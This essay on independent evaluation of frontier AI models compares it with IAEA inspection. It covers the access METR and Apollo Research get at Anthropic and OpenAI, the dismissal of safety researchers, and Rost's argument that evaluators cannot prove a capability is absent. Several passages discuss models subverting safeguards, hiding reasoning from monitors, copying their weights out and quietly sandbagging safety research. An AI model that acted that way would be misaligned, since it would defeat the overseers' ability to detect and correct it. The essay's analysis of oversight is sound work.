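AI developers write most of the risk reports on their own models, whereas the IAEA does not build the reactors it inspects. A developer that finds a high risk may have to delay a product while its competitors carry on. The developer also decides which tests to run and which records to search.

Outside evaluators are the usual answer, and the terms they work under improved during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the older kind of arrangement, and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced employee-like access for a METR team, and the Italian news site Punto Informatico gave the details in *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. In November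 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms.

| Assessment | What the assessors can see | What the developer can withhold from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Any part, or the whole review (it withheld nothing) |
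| METR on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Non-public information, though METR could disclose that this had happened |
| METR's team of six at Anthropic | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Information in categories fixed beforehand |
| Apollo's team of six at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring results and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

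Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These resemble the IAEA's technical objectives because each gives an outsider something specific to look for. If all four were true, a model would have little chance of subverting OpenAI's safeguards unnoticed. But a model that hid its reasoning well enough could make all four appear true, so the fourth claim supports the other three.

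thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know about the gap.

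Outsiders also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the end of September OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had worked within the company's normal practice, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. According to Mediafax, OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedure. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell an evaluator less.

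### Inspection without anything to weigh

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) objects to the idea of an "IAEA for AI". He argues that people can trust the IAEA's findings because inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material. Evaluators can show that an AI model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A nuclear inspector also doesn't need to be as capable as the government being inspected, whereas someone judging what a model can do may need to be as capable as the model. Unless designers solve this problem, Rost thinks, they will copy the IAEA's institutional form without the kind of evidence that supports its findings.

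Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A quantity of plutonium weighs the same whoever measures it, but Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

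Rost's contrast holds for declared material but is overstated for secret work. The IAEA can't prove that a country has no hidden plant either, as Syria's long-hidden fuel showed. It still has an advantage, because a hidden plant needs a building, equipment and uranium, each of which may leave evidence, while a model's hidden ability may leave none until the model uses it.

The objection therefore matters much more for some of Anthropic's pathways than for others. A model has to move a very large file across a network to copy its weights out of the company, and engineers can limit and record that traffic without understanding how the model thinks. If a model does safety research slightly worse than it could, there is no transfer to detect and no gap in the records, so an evaluator would have to know how good the work should have been to notice the problem.
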